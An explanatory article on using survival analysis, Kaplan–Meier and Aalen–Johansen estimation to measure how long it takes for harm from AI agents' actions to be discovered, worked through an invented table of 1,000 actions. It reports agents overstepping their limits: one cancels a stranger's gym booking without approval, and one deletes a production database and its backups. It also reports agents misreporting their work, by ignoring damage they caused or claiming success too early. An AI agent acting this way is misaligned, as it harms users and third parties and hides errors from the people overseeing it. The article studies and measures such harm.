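# Competing-risks estimation of the time to discovering harm from AI agents' actions

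## What is being estimated, and why is a simple count not enough?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or the failure of a machine part. Competing-risks estimation is the part of it that handles cases where a different event can come first and end the wait. Both can be applied to AI agents, which are software systems, usually built on a language model, that use outside tools to carry out tasks such as booking classes, deleting files, sending payments and merging code. Some of these actions do harm, and people may take days or months to notice. An operator who wants to know how often this happens has to work from a record that is still growing and in which some actions can no longer be tracked.

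### A cancelled place in a gym queue

Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), described one such action on 11 August 2026. An AI agent working on a man's gym bookings removed another customer from a waiting list without the man's explicit approval, and the agent could not reverse the removal. ASD took the case from an ABC News report published the day before.

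The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives more of the sequence. The user, Andrew, was fourth on the list and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that Andrew was now third. Andrew told it to undo the change. At 8.48pm the agent wrote back that it could not, because the booking software let one customer cancel another's reservation but blocked anyone from joining the waiting list for someone else. The removed customer would have to rejoin at the back.

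This case has four moments to distinguish. The action is the cancellation. The harm is the lost place in the queue, which followed at once, though it could also be dated to when a spot in the class opened and went to someone else. Discovery came when Andrew read the agent's message and saw what it had done. Repair would have been the customer's return to first place, which did not happen. The case therefore has a discovery date but no repair date, and a log with only one date per incident would not distinguish between the two.

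Here, an *executed action* is a completed operation by an AI agent that changed something outside the agent. *Discovery* is the first time a named party recognises and records that an executed action caused harm. The delay before discovery depends on which party is named. Andrew found out quickly, so his delay is short. The gym's software provider had a chance to find out when Andrew had the agent email it about the flaw. As far as The Next Web could tell, nobody contacted the customer who lost the place, so the customer's delay may not have ended.

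Andrew knew because the agent told him, but users can't rely on that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents damaging people's files. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the reports that covered the user's awareness, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% realised only later. That 10% is probably too low an estimate for agents' actions in general, because users who never notice that a file is missing don't report it.

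Quick discovery does not guarantee repair either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, treats as separate questions whether anyone notices an error, whether there is still time to stop the action, and whether the people affected can undo it or get a remedy. In one of its cases, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react and stop it.

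Of the four moments, the action is the easiest to date. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agent systems and found clear descriptions of monitoring or traces in 37, of recovery or rollback in 2, and of a route for challenging an action in 1. These counts cover only documented controls, and the systems may have others. If real deployments resemble their documentation, an analyst will usually have the time of the action but will have to search for the time of discovery.

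### The terms

The time to discovery is measured for each action from its execution until harm is discovered, if it ever is. Observation often ends before discovery, which is called *right censoring*. The analyst then has only a lower limit on the discovery time. For example, if an agent carried out an action 30 days ago and no harm has been discovered, the analyst knows only that any discovery will take more than 30 days.

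A *competing event* also ends follow-up, but it either prevents any later discovery of harm or prevents anyone from observing it. If an operator restores a deleted folder on day 20, nobody will find the folder missing on day 40.

Textbooks have not always made this distinction. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) listed three ways censoring can occur: the study closes before the patient has had the event, researchers lose touch with the patient, or the patient has a different event that makes further follow-up impossible. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) warns against treating such a different event as censoring when it precludes the event of interest, and calls it a competing risk. Its example is a patient who dies of cancer and so can no longer die of heart disease, however long the study continues.

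Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, distinguish censoring, after which the event of interest will still occur at an unobserved date, from a competing event, after which it can no longer occur. For agents' actions, we can say only that harm may still be discovered after censoring, because most actions presumably do no harm.

The distinction matters because, as Austin and colleagues explain, the ordinary methods for censored data assume that subjects who have left observation by a given time have the same future risk as those who remain. This is plausible for actions whose record is short only because of the date of the analysis, unless the agent or its tasks had changed in the meantime. It is much less plausible for actions that someone rolled back, since they may well have done so because something looked wrong.

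The *risk set* at a given time consists of the actions still under observation just before then that have had no discovery and no competing event. The *hazard* is the rate at which an event occurs among the actions in the risk set. The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate for one type of event when several types are possible. An action that leaves the risk set on day 20 is not counted in the hazard on day 40, either as a discovered harm or as an action without one.

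With these terms the target is easy to write down. Let *T* be the number of days from execution to whichever comes first, a discovery or a competing event, and let *D* be the type of event that came. The quantity of interest is

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*, *D* = discovery),

the probability that someone has discovered harm from the action by day *t*, with no competing event before that. Austin and colleagues call this the cumulative incidence function. The difficulty is that the analyst does not always see *T*. For a censored action the file shows only how long the observation lasted. It is also a probability of discovery, and a harm that nobody ever finds does not enter into it.

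### A thousand actions

Suppose an operator records 1,000 executed actions and follows each for up to 90 days. The numbers below are invented and simplified to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Day | What happens | Number of actions | Risk set just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Someone discovers harm | 20 | 1,000 |
| 20 | Operators roll the actions back | 300 | 980 |
| 30 | Observation ends (recent actions) | 180 | 680 |
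| 40 | Someone discovers harm | 20 | 500 |
| 50 | Accounts close and follow-up stops | 200 | 480 |
| 60 | Observation ends | 80 | 280 |
| 70 | Someone discovers harm | 20 | 200 |
| 90 | Still under observation, no discovery | 180 | 180 |

Twenty harms come to light on each of days 10, 40 and 70, so a chart of discoveries over time would look flat. But the risk set, meaning the actions still being watched, shrinks from 1,000 to 500 to 200 over those days. The cause-specific hazard of discovery therefore rises fivefold, from 2% to 4% to 10%, which a simple count of harms doesn't show.

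A simple count divides 60 discoveries by 1,000 actions, giving 6.0%. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, call this figure the incidence proportion and describe it as by far the most common way to estimate the risk of a side effect in standard medical safety reporting. It estimates the probability that the event happens before observation ends. According to Rufibach and colleagues, it accounts correctly for competing events but not for censoring.

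In the simple count, the 300 rolled-back actions from the table stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator. This is correct if the question is how often harm is discovered while operators continue to roll actions back. But the count is wrong for the 260 actions whose observation ended early, 180 on day 30 and 80 on day 60. Nobody could have recorded a discovery on day 40 or day 70 for the 180, or on day 70 for the 80. Dividing by 1,000 treats all 260 as if someone had watched them for 90 days and found no harm.

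The share of these 1,000 actions that lead to a discovery by day 90 could be anywhere from 6.0%, if none of the 260 do, to 32.0% (320 in 1,000), if all of them do. The true share is surely much nearer 6.0%, but it can't be determined from the record alone. Any single figure requires an assumption about what happened to the 260 after the analyst stopped looking.

A surgeon's case series from the 1890s shows the same flaw with real patients. William Halsted published the histories of his first fifty breast cancer operations, performed between June 1889 and February 1894, with follow-up until early March 1894. Nineteen patients had died, which gives a crude survival rate of 62%, but the most recent patient had been followed for only about a month. Stalpers and Kaplan (2018), in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, reanalysed the histories with a method that allows for short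 follow-up and found that only 41% survived more than three years. Halsted's 62% was the correct share of patients alive in March 1894, but it was a poor estimate of long-term survival because it counted recent patients the same as those who had already lived for years after the operation.

Throwing out the incomplete records doesn't fix this, because it favors actions with a discovered harm. Those actions stay in the sample however short their history, while actions without a discovery stay only if they reach day 90. In the table, that would leave the 60 actions with a discovery and the 180 that reached day 90 without one, and the share would rise to 60 in 240, or 25%.

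*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, the 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier behind the standard method for censored data, illustrates the same mistake with a durability test. Of 100 items tested for two years, 15 survived, so the estimated two-year survival is 0.15. A second batch of 1,000 items had been tested for only one year, and 750 of them had failed. An analyst who pools the batches and ignores the 250 one-year survivors gets 15 out of 850, or about 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier called "an absurd result".

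The operator could instead wait until every action is 90 days old. That would resolve the 260, but the operator would have to wait three months for complete results on the newest actions, and the agent may have changed by then.

Survival methods use the short records for as long as they last. Applied to this table they give two further answers, 8.5% and 15.3%, and the gap between those comes entirely from the treatment of the 500 rollbacks and account closures. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which treats them as competing events, gives 8.5%. This is the estimated chance that someone discovers harm from an action within 90 days, in a world where operators keep rolling actions back and accounts keep closing as they did here. It assumes that the 260 actions with short records would have gone on like the ones that stayed under observation. (Whether a closed account really belongs with the rollbacks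 is open to argument.)

If an analyst treats the rollbacks and closures as ordinary censoring, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 15.3%. This estimates the probability of discovering harm if there were no rollbacks or closures, and it is valid only if the 500 actions censored this way would have led to discoveries at the same rate as the rest.

The choice of estimate affects how an operator staffs a complaints desk. If the next 1,000 actions are like these and the operator follows every one for the full 90 days, it can expect about 85 discoveries. The raw share would give 60, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would give 153.

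## When does the clock start, and which events stop it?

The 8.5% and 15.3% figures come from the same table of 1,000 actions, which required several choices before any estimation. Each row counts single actions, day 0 is the day of execution, and a rollback on day 20 ends the wait. A real operator has to make these choices too, preferably before looking at the harms, because some of them change the answer a lot.

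### What counts as one action?

An analyst can divide an agent's work by tool call (a single request to another program), by task or by account. In the invented data, 60 of 1,000 actions led to a discovery of harm, or 6%. If the 1,000 actions belonged to 100 accounts and the discovered harms fell in 15 of them, 15% of accounts had at least one. A complaints desk needs the rate per action, while someone deciding whether customers should have the agent probably needs the rate per account.

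*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how the unit of counting can change the result. It covers 854,139 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 software projects. With every line counted once, 50.3% of human code and 23.3% of agent code had been changed or deleted by the end of 2025. With every pull request (a batch of changes submitted together) counted once, the shares were 34.8% and 28.1%, so the gap shrank from 27 points to about 7. Over a third of the human lines were in third-party or generated files, which projects tend to replace as a whole, and a few very large contributions dominated the count by line. An agent that sends 5,000 emails in one task would distort a count by tool call in the same way.

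A single tool call can involve more than one action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates the request that an agent sends, the change that the receiving system commits, and the effect that the user wanted. These may not match if a connection drops partway through. For example, an agent asks to renew a subscription and the payment service takes the money, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice.

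UndoBench deliberately makes confirmations go missing. When the test software simply re-sent failed requests, up to three times, it caused duplicate effects in 512 of 960 trials (53.3%). Attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, lowered the rate only to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve test workflows had a receiving system that used the keys. These rates apply once a confirmation has gone missing and don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

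An action counts as executed when its change is committed, because that is when something outside the agent changes. Suppose a subscription renewal goes through but appears to the agent to have failed, so the agent tries again and succeeds. The agent's log would show one failed renewal and one successful one, while the payment service's records would show two charges. An operator who counts only the calls the agent saw succeed will miss some actions that went wrong.

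### Day zero

The clock should start when the change takes effect in the outside system. Studies of agent-written code already do this. *Will It Survive?* (2026) starts the clock for each piece of code at its merge, when a project accepts it into the main version, and follows it until 31 December 2025. The last pull requests in the data date from 1 August, so every piece has at least five months of follow-up. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) also starts the clock for each line at its merge date. The agent may have written the code days earlier, but nobody using the main version could encounter it until the merge.

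Starting the clock at the first complaint would be a serious mistake, because actions that drew no complaint would have no start time, and for the rest, the delay to be measured would already be over.

Starting the clock at the first log entry causes a less obvious problem, which statisticians call *delayed entry*. Suppose the operator in the example switches on logging when half of the 1,000 actions are already 15 days old. Staff recover those older actions from the dates in the affected applications. But ten of the 20 harms discovered on day 10 came from the older half, and staff have since fixed them by hand and left no trace, so the file holds only 990 actions.

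Only 500 of the 990 actions were under observation on day 10. The other 490 are older, and any older action with a discovery that day would be missing from the file. The hazard on day 10 is therefore 10 in 500, or 2%, the same as in the complete data. An analyst who treats all 990 as watched from day 0 gets 10 in 990, or about 1%.

The remedy is to add each action to the risk set on the day its record begins, at its true age. The 490 enter at day 15, and from then on the risk sets match the original table. Resetting their clocks to the start of logging would be wrong too, since a harm discovered 40 days after execution would be recorded as a delay of 25 days. *Rationale and statistical concept of a meta-analytic study* (Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2019), the plan for a drug-safety project called SAVVY, uses formulas in which every patient is at risk from time zero. That suits a trial,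 which records side effects from the start of treatment. An operator with actions older than its log needs an entry date for each one, and has to assume that the actions entering late resemble the others of the same age.

### Whose discovery, and on what date?

As the gym case showed, the delay depends on who has to notice the harm. An operator could define the discovering party as its own staff, the user, the person harmed, or whichever of them notices first. The last option gives the highest count of discoveries and the shortest delays, but it works only if all of them can report. Staff are the easiest choice because they usually open a dated ticket.

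The agent's own account is weak evidence either way. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Task-State Governance* that agents often report success too early. In their prototype, TaskVM, a separate checker looks at the screen before a task counts as complete. When an agent admits a mistake, as Andrew's did, the discovery dates from when the named party reads and records the admission.

The available date often records an event other than the discovery of harm. *Will It Survive?* counts a piece of code as surviving until someone changes or deletes it, and treats either event as neutral because people also rewrite code to add features. Xia and Miller get closer to harm by sorting changes by purpose. A bug fix implies that someone found a bug, but the fix may come an hour or months after the discovery. An operator who has only repair tickets will overstate the time to discovery for the same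 reason.

Discoveries can also be false. Rahman and colleagues checked three ways of tracking lines against hand-assigned labels. The method that relied on line numbers was right about only 35.9% of the changes it reported, and it overstated the share of changed lines by a factor of about 2.4. An automatic detector of harm also needs to be checked against hand-assigned labels.

Sometimes an operator can narrow the date only to a range. Staff might flag cases as harmful without dating the flag, while a manager reviews the files on days 30, 60 and 90. If a case has no flag on day 30 and has one on day 60, someone discovered the harm in between. This is *interval censoring*. One of the studies that Rahman and colleagues compare, by Popescu and colleagues, produces data of this kind, since it checked lines of code within three days, one week and three weeks. (If the named party learns of the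 harm from the review itself, the review date is the exact discovery date. The uncertain date is then the one on which the harm began.)

Treating the review date as the exact discovery date makes discoveries look later than they were. In the example, discoveries on day 40 would move to day 60, and the estimated probability of discovery by day 45 would be 2.0% instead of 4.7%. The 90-day estimate would stay at 8.5%, but only because no ordinary censoring happens to fall between a discovery and the next review. It is safer to store the dates of both the last review without a flag and the first review with one, and to use a method for interval-censored data.

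### Which endings compete with discovery?

Statisticians don't fully agree on what a competing event is. Rufibach and colleagues quote a definition by Gooley and colleagues, under which a competing event either rules out the event of interest or "fundamentally alters the probability" of it. The SAVVY project, whose findings Rufibach and colleagues summarise, instead counts events that either rule out the side effect being studied or stop it from being recorded.

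The two definitions differ when applied to agents' actions. If an operator emails customers on day 25 and asks them to check their statements, discovery becomes much more likely, so the email could count as a competing event under Gooley's wording. It does not count under SAVVY's, because recording continues. SAVVY's definition seems more useful here, since there is no reason to stop watching an action just when someone may be about to find out what it did. If closing an account ends the operator's record but doesn't change the customer's chance of noticing, the closure is a competing event under SAVVY's wording but not under Gooley's.

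By Stegherr and colleagues' rule of thumb, a competing event must stop the recording of the side effect and be something the patient would regard as part of the illness or its treatment. A patient who stops taking a drug because of a different side effect, and whose records end there, has had a competing event. A patient who reaches the planned end of the trial is censored. For agents, the first condition applies directly, and the second becomes whether the event that ended the record had anything to do with the action or its consequences.

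SAVVY also separates "hard" competing events, such as death, after which the side effect can't happen, from "soft" ones, such as withdrawal from a study, after which it could happen but nobody would record it. Because it is debatable whether soft events should count as competing events, the project planned each analysis twice, once with both kinds and once with death alone. The 200 account closures in the invented data are soft. If the operator codes them as ordinary censoring and leaves the 300 rollbacks as competing events, the Aalen–Johansen estimate rises from 8.5% to 11.2%. The lower figure covers only discoveries made before an account closes, while the higher one estimates what would be discovered if accounts stayed open. The higher estimate holds only if the closed accounts were no riskier than the rest, which is doubtful if customers left because something had gone wrong.

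| Ending | Can harm still come to light? | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rollback before any harm | No, the rollback prevented it | Competing event |
| Partial rollback | Yes | Not an ending; follow-up continues |
| Rollback because someone found harm | Someone has already found it | Discovery, on the date of the finding |
| Account closure that ends the record | Yes, but the operator may never hear of it | Competing event, with a second analysis as censoring |
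| System retirement on a preset date, recording stops | Yes | Right censoring |
| System retirement on suspicion of harm, recording stops | Yes, and perhaps more often than elsewhere | Competing event, never ordinary censoring |
| Log deletion on a fixed schedule | Yes | Right censoring |
| Planned end of follow-up | Yes | Right censoring |

Rollbacks need the most care with dates. If a customer reports a missing folder on day 18 and staff restore it on day 20, discovery happens on day 18, and the rollback is too late to count as a competing event. An operator with a record of only the rollback would code the same action as harm prevented. Even a technically complete rollback can come after the harm. If the customer needed the folder for a deadline on day 15, restoring it on day 20 doesn't undo the missed deadline, so follow-up should continue until someone discovers what happened or another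 event ends it.

*How to assess success of treatment when using multiple doses*, a paper on medical abortion, calls censoring informative if the event that interrupts observation changes the chance of the main event. A system's retirement date fixed a year ahead is unrelated to any particular action, but a retirement that follows a worrying report may be related to what the system did. Coding the second kind as ordinary censoring would assume that harm from the system's actions is no more likely to be discovered later than harm from actions by systems that nobody suspected. If the suspicion amounted to recognising harm from a specific action, that action should be coded as a discovery.

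Follow-up may not have to end when an agent is retired. Its earlier payments and deletions still stand, and people can keep reporting harm as long as someone takes complaints and keeps the records. The same applies to closed accounts if former customers can still get in touch.

Deleting logs ends the operator's view of an action, which meets SAVVY's first condition, but it doesn't change the action or its effects, so it fails the second. It therefore counts as censoring if the deletion follows a schedule. Deleting the logs of one disputed transaction is different, because the decision to delete them may be related to the harm.

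### Why an undo command is not a complete rollback

The first two rows of the table depend on telling complete rollbacks from partial ones, and a log entry that reads "undo succeeded" can't do that. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a vocabulary for the difference. They sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes:

- R0 actions have no outside effect.
- R1 actions allow exact restoration of the earlier state.
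- R2 actions allow a further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost.
- R3 actions need a person, an outside process or open-ended effort to put right.
- R4 actions are irreversible, and they include sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever does the restoring already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup provides the record but doesn't keep the changed state from reaching outsiders.

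Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and put only 31 in R1. One of the two then reviewed a sample that included all 31, kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to harder classes. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review doesn't independently measure accuracy, but it does suggest that people should be slow to call an action restorable.

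The pair also tested undo procedures on small artificial files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. The test program then restored the saved copy, which erased the second writer's work in all four versions. A merge that took the later edit into account removed only the agent's change in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

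In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, the documented undo for a commit (a saved set of changes) restored everything the researchers measured in both ordinary cases. In both cases where a merge was in progress, it lost the markers of the unfinished merge. In both cases where a colleague had committed something after the agent did, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

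Whether closing a browser tab could be reversed depended on the browser and the page. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice. The results do show that an undo command can run without an error and still leave damage, some of it caused by the undo itself. If an agent's rollback deletes a colleague's paragraph, the rollback is a new executed action with its own day zero.

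Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish between reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. Their example of compensation is a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, which offsets the notification without erasing it from anyone's memory. In their benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two comparison agents restored it in none of their 8 such trials because neither had a restore function.

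In the invented data, the 300 rollbacks on day 20 therefore need checking. If 60 of them were partial, those 60 actions belong in the risk set after day 20. If their later outcomes match those of the other actions, the estimated probability of discovery by day 90 rises from 8.5% to 9.1%. It would rise further if the 60 were riskier than the rest.

Reversibility also affects which actions get into the file. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, all by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different rules would have paused the agent for a person's approval. In 29 runs, they could tie an attacker's success to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before changes to data would have paused the agent at 18 of the 29. A rule based on the classes, which also requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination, would have paused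 it at all 29. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the second rule would have required only slightly more approvals than the first, 1,904 instead of 1,895.

All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak, because the request can carry data out. The replay involved no real approvals, so it can't show how much harm the rule would prevent. But an operator whose file lists only changes to data would have no row for any of the 11. A leak can't be undone, and its victims may take a long time to notice it.

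### What to record for each action

According to Stegherr and colleagues, SAVVY's analysis files need only five columns: a number for the type of side effect, a patient number, the treatment group, the days to the event, and a code for the event (the side effect, a hard competing event, a soft one, or censoring). By the time these files are made, trial staff have already worked out when the clock starts and why each record ends. An operator has to store the facts behind those decisions.

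| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the action, task, account and agent version | Changing the unit; grouping related actions |
| Time of execution, taken from the outside system | Day zero |
| Date on which recording began | Delayed entry |
| Date of discovery and the party who made it | The endpoint, separately for each party |
| Last check without a discovery and first check with one | Interval censoring |
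| Date the harm began, if anyone can establish it | Telling late harm from late discovery |
| Date, reason and extent of any rollback | Telling prevention, partial repair and discovery apart |
| Evidence that the earlier state returned, that later work survived, and that no outsider saw the change | Deciding whether a rollback was complete |
| Date and reason of any closure, retirement or log deletion | Telling competing events from censoring |
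| Last date on which someone could have recorded a discovery | Right censoring |

The identifiers, the execution time and a copy of the earlier state have to go into the file when the agent acts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that condensing an agent's memory can remove the exact identifier, date or handle that a later step needs. A log outside the agent's memory avoids that loss. Staff should record the reason for a rollback or closure the same day, because an entry such as "rolled back, day 20" fits three rows of the table of endings.

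## How are the Kaplan–Meier and cumulative incidence estimates calculated?

The analyst needs to know the day each action's record begins, the day it ends and why it ended. Both estimates use the same discovery hazards, which in the invented data are 2% on day 10, 4% on day 40 and 10% on day 70. The estimates differ in the share of actions to which the analyst applies each hazard.

### Kaplan–Meier as a product

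The durability test that Kaplan and Meier used to show the danger of ignoring incomplete records also shows how to use them properly. Of the 1,100 items in the two batches, 280 survived the first year of testing, a share of 0.255. Only the smaller batch was tested for a second year, and 15 of its 30 remaining items survived, a share of 0.50. To last two years, an item has to survive the first year and then the second, so the estimated two-year survival is 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.127. The 250 items whose test stopped after a year count towards the 0.255 but not the 0.50.

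The method for agents' actions is the same, with days of discovery in place of years. Let *X* be the day on which someone discovers harm from an action, and let *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on be the days on which discoveries occur in the file. An action is still without a discovery after day *t*ⱼ only if it had none up to the previous discovery day and then got past day *t*ⱼ as well:

Pr(*X* > *t*ⱼ) = Pr(*X* > *t*ⱼ₋₁) × Pr(*X* > *t*ⱼ given *X* > *t*ⱼ₋₁).

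If *n*ⱼ actions are in the risk set just before day *t*ⱼ and people discover harm from *d*ⱼ of them that day, the analyst estimates the last factor as 1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ. Repeating this for each discovery day up to *t* gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of actions without a discovery:

*K*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … , with one factor for each discovery day up to *t*.

Here is the calculation for the 1,000 actions, with rollbacks and account closures coded as ordinary censoring.

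| Day | Risk set just before | Discoveries | Share that gets past the day | *K*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 40 | 500 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.941 |
| 70 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.847 |

The product is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.847, so one minus Kaplan–Meier is 15.3%. Rollbacks and closures add no factors to the product and affect it only by shrinking the risk sets. If no action had left early, the risk set on day 40 would have been 980 instead of 500, and the hazard with the same 20 discoveries would have been about 2%.

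The estimate changes only on days with a discovery. If a discovery and a censoring have the same date, Kaplan and Meier put the discovery first, so the censored action still counts in that day's risk set. This matters for a file that stores dates without times. If observation of the 180 recent actions had ended on day 40 instead of day 30, that day's risk set would have been 680, and the hazard would have been 2.9% instead of 4%.

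The estimate also covers only the period of observation. In a small example, Kaplan and Meier follow eight items, of which four die and four drop out of observation, the last of them at 12.1 months. Estimated survival at that time is 21/80, and afterward it could be anywhere between zero and 21/80. For the 1,000 actions, the estimate ends at day 90, and a forecast for day 120 would need a further assumption.

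Kaplan and Meier also warn against averaging estimates from many very small samples, because the average tends to be biased. An operator with 100 accounts should therefore pool the actions from all of them and calculate one curve, rather than averaging 100 separate curves.

In their 1958 paper, Kaplan and Meier called their estimate the product-limit estimate. They credited the idea to a 1912 proposal by Böhmer, which later writers seem to have overlooked.

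### The assumption about censored actions

The factor of 0.90 for day 70 comes from only 200 actions. The analyst applies it to all actions with no discovery so far, including those whose observation ended weeks earlier. This is justified only under *independent censoring*, the assumption that censored actions have the same future risk as the rest. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, note that the assumption can hold within groups of similar subjects even if it fails for the sample as a whole.

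Putter and colleagues are more cautious about people who leave a study early than about records that stop because the study ended. If healthy participants drop out because they don't need the study's medical care, those who stay are sicker than those who left, and the estimated risk is too high. If participants leave because they have become very ill, the estimate is too low. Both could happen with AI agents. Customers who have had no trouble may stop checking their accounts, and customers who suspect damage may switch to another company.

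Even when follow-up stops only because the study ends, the estimate can mislead if something changed during the study. Kaplan and Meier's example is a surgical technique that changed five years before the analysis, so that only patients with less than five years of follow-up had the new operation. Suppose the operator had moved to a new version of its agent 60 days before the analysis. Every action by the new version would have been followed for at most 60 days, and the 10% hazard on day 70 would come entirely from the old version.

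Nobody can detect such a problem from a file that contains only end dates and reasons. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model with independent losses can always reproduce the observed rates of death and loss, but so can many models with dependent losses. They recommend finding another variable that explains some of the dependence and dividing the sample by it. Agent version is an obvious choice here. Type of action is another, since a payment and a file edit probably differ both in how long the operator keeps the record and in how quickly people notice harm. Each group has to be large enough for its own estimate, though, and if the new version has no records beyond day 60, dividing the sample will only show that its hazard on day 70 is unknown.

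A decision to stop observing can depend on the data without invalidating the estimates. Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, allow censoring to depend in almost any way on what the observers have already seen and on unrelated random events. For example, an operator could decide in advance to end the study at the sixtieth discovery. But ending observation of particular actions because a staff member has an unrecorded hunch about them could invalidate the estimates, since the hunch may predict harm.

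### Aalen–Johansen as a sum

Competing events require a different calculation, because an action that someone rolled back on day 20 is no longer at risk of discovery on day 70. The probability that a discovery occurs on day 70 is that day's discovery hazard multiplied by the share of actions that reach the day with no event of any type. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, 0.941, is the share with no *discovery* and does not account for the rollbacks and closures.

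Let the list of days now include those with a rollback or closure, and let *c*ⱼ be the number of competing events on day *t*ⱼ. The share of actions with no event of any type after day *t*ⱼ is

*S*ⱼ = *S*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − (*d*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ), starting from *S*₀ = 1.

This is a Kaplan–Meier estimate too, except that discoveries, rollbacks and closures all count as events. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of the cumulative incidence of discovery is then

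*F*(*t*) = *S*₀ × *d*₁/*n*₁ + *S*₁ × *d*₂/*n*₂ + … , with one term for each event day up to *t*.

Each term in the cumulative incidence estimate is the probability of having had no event so far, multiplied by the current discovery hazard. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) teaches medical researchers to calculate the estimate by hand in two steps, first working out the event-free probabilities and then adding up the terms. The table combines both steps.

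| Day | Event | Hazard | Share with no event just before | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Discovery | 20/1,000 = 2.0% | 1.0000 | 0.0200 |
| 20 | Rollback | 300/980 = 30.6% | 0.9800 | 0.3000 |
| 40 | Discovery | 20/500 = 4.0% | 0.6800 | 0.0272 |
| 50 | Account closure | 200/480 = 41.7% | 0.6528 | 0.2720 |
| 70 | Discovery | 20/200 = 10.0% | 0.3808 | 0.0381 |

The three discovery rows add up to 0.0200 + 0.0272 + 0.0381 = 0.0853, or 8.5%. Rollbacks account for 30.0% and closures for 27.2%. The remaining 34.3% of actions had no event by day 90, and the four shares total 100%.

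Days 30 and 60, when observation of some actions ended without an event, have no row. This censoring shrinks the risk set but does not change the event-free share, so the share is still 0.68 on day 40 although only 500 of the 1,000 actions remain under observation. The estimate for closures is 27.2%, although the operator recorded only 200, because it includes another 72 expected among the 180 actions whose observation ended on day 30. Similarly, the 8.5% estimate for discoveries includes the 60 recorded and about 25 more expected among the 260 actions whose observation ended early.

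Aalen and Johansen derived this result by solving a more general problem, in which subjects can move among any finite number of states. The invented data have four states: no event yet, harm discovered, rolled back, and account closed. For each event day, the analyst writes a table, or matrix, of the estimated probabilities of moving from each state to every other. On day 40, an action with no event yet has a probability of 0.96 of staying in that state and 0.04 of moving to "harm discovered". Actions in the other three states stay where they are. Multiplying the matrices in date order gives the probability of being in each state by day 90. For an action that starts with no event, these probabilities are the four shares above. With only two states, "no discovery" and "discovery", the same multiplication gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

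Competing risks are the simple case in which subjects can leave only the starting state. Aalen proposed the estimator for that case in 1973, and the 1978 paper extended it to cases where subjects can also leave other states. An operator might need the extension for partial rollbacks, which don't end follow-up. "Partly rolled back" could be a fifth state with its own hazard of discovery.

Therneau (2026), in *Package ‘survival’*, lists both Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen curves among the core routines of a widely used add-on to the statistical language R. The program returns Aalen–Johansen curves if the analyst gives each type of event its own value in the status column, and Kaplan–Meier curves if the analyst codes discovery as 1 and everything else as 0. In the second case, the output does not show that 500 of the zeros were rollbacks and closures.

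### A check by addition

This mistake can easily be caught by adding up the estimates for the different types of event. An action can have only one type of event first, so the probabilities of the different types must add up to the probability of having any event. Austin and colleagues note that cumulative incidence estimates do add up to this probability, while separate Kaplan–Meier estimates add up to more.

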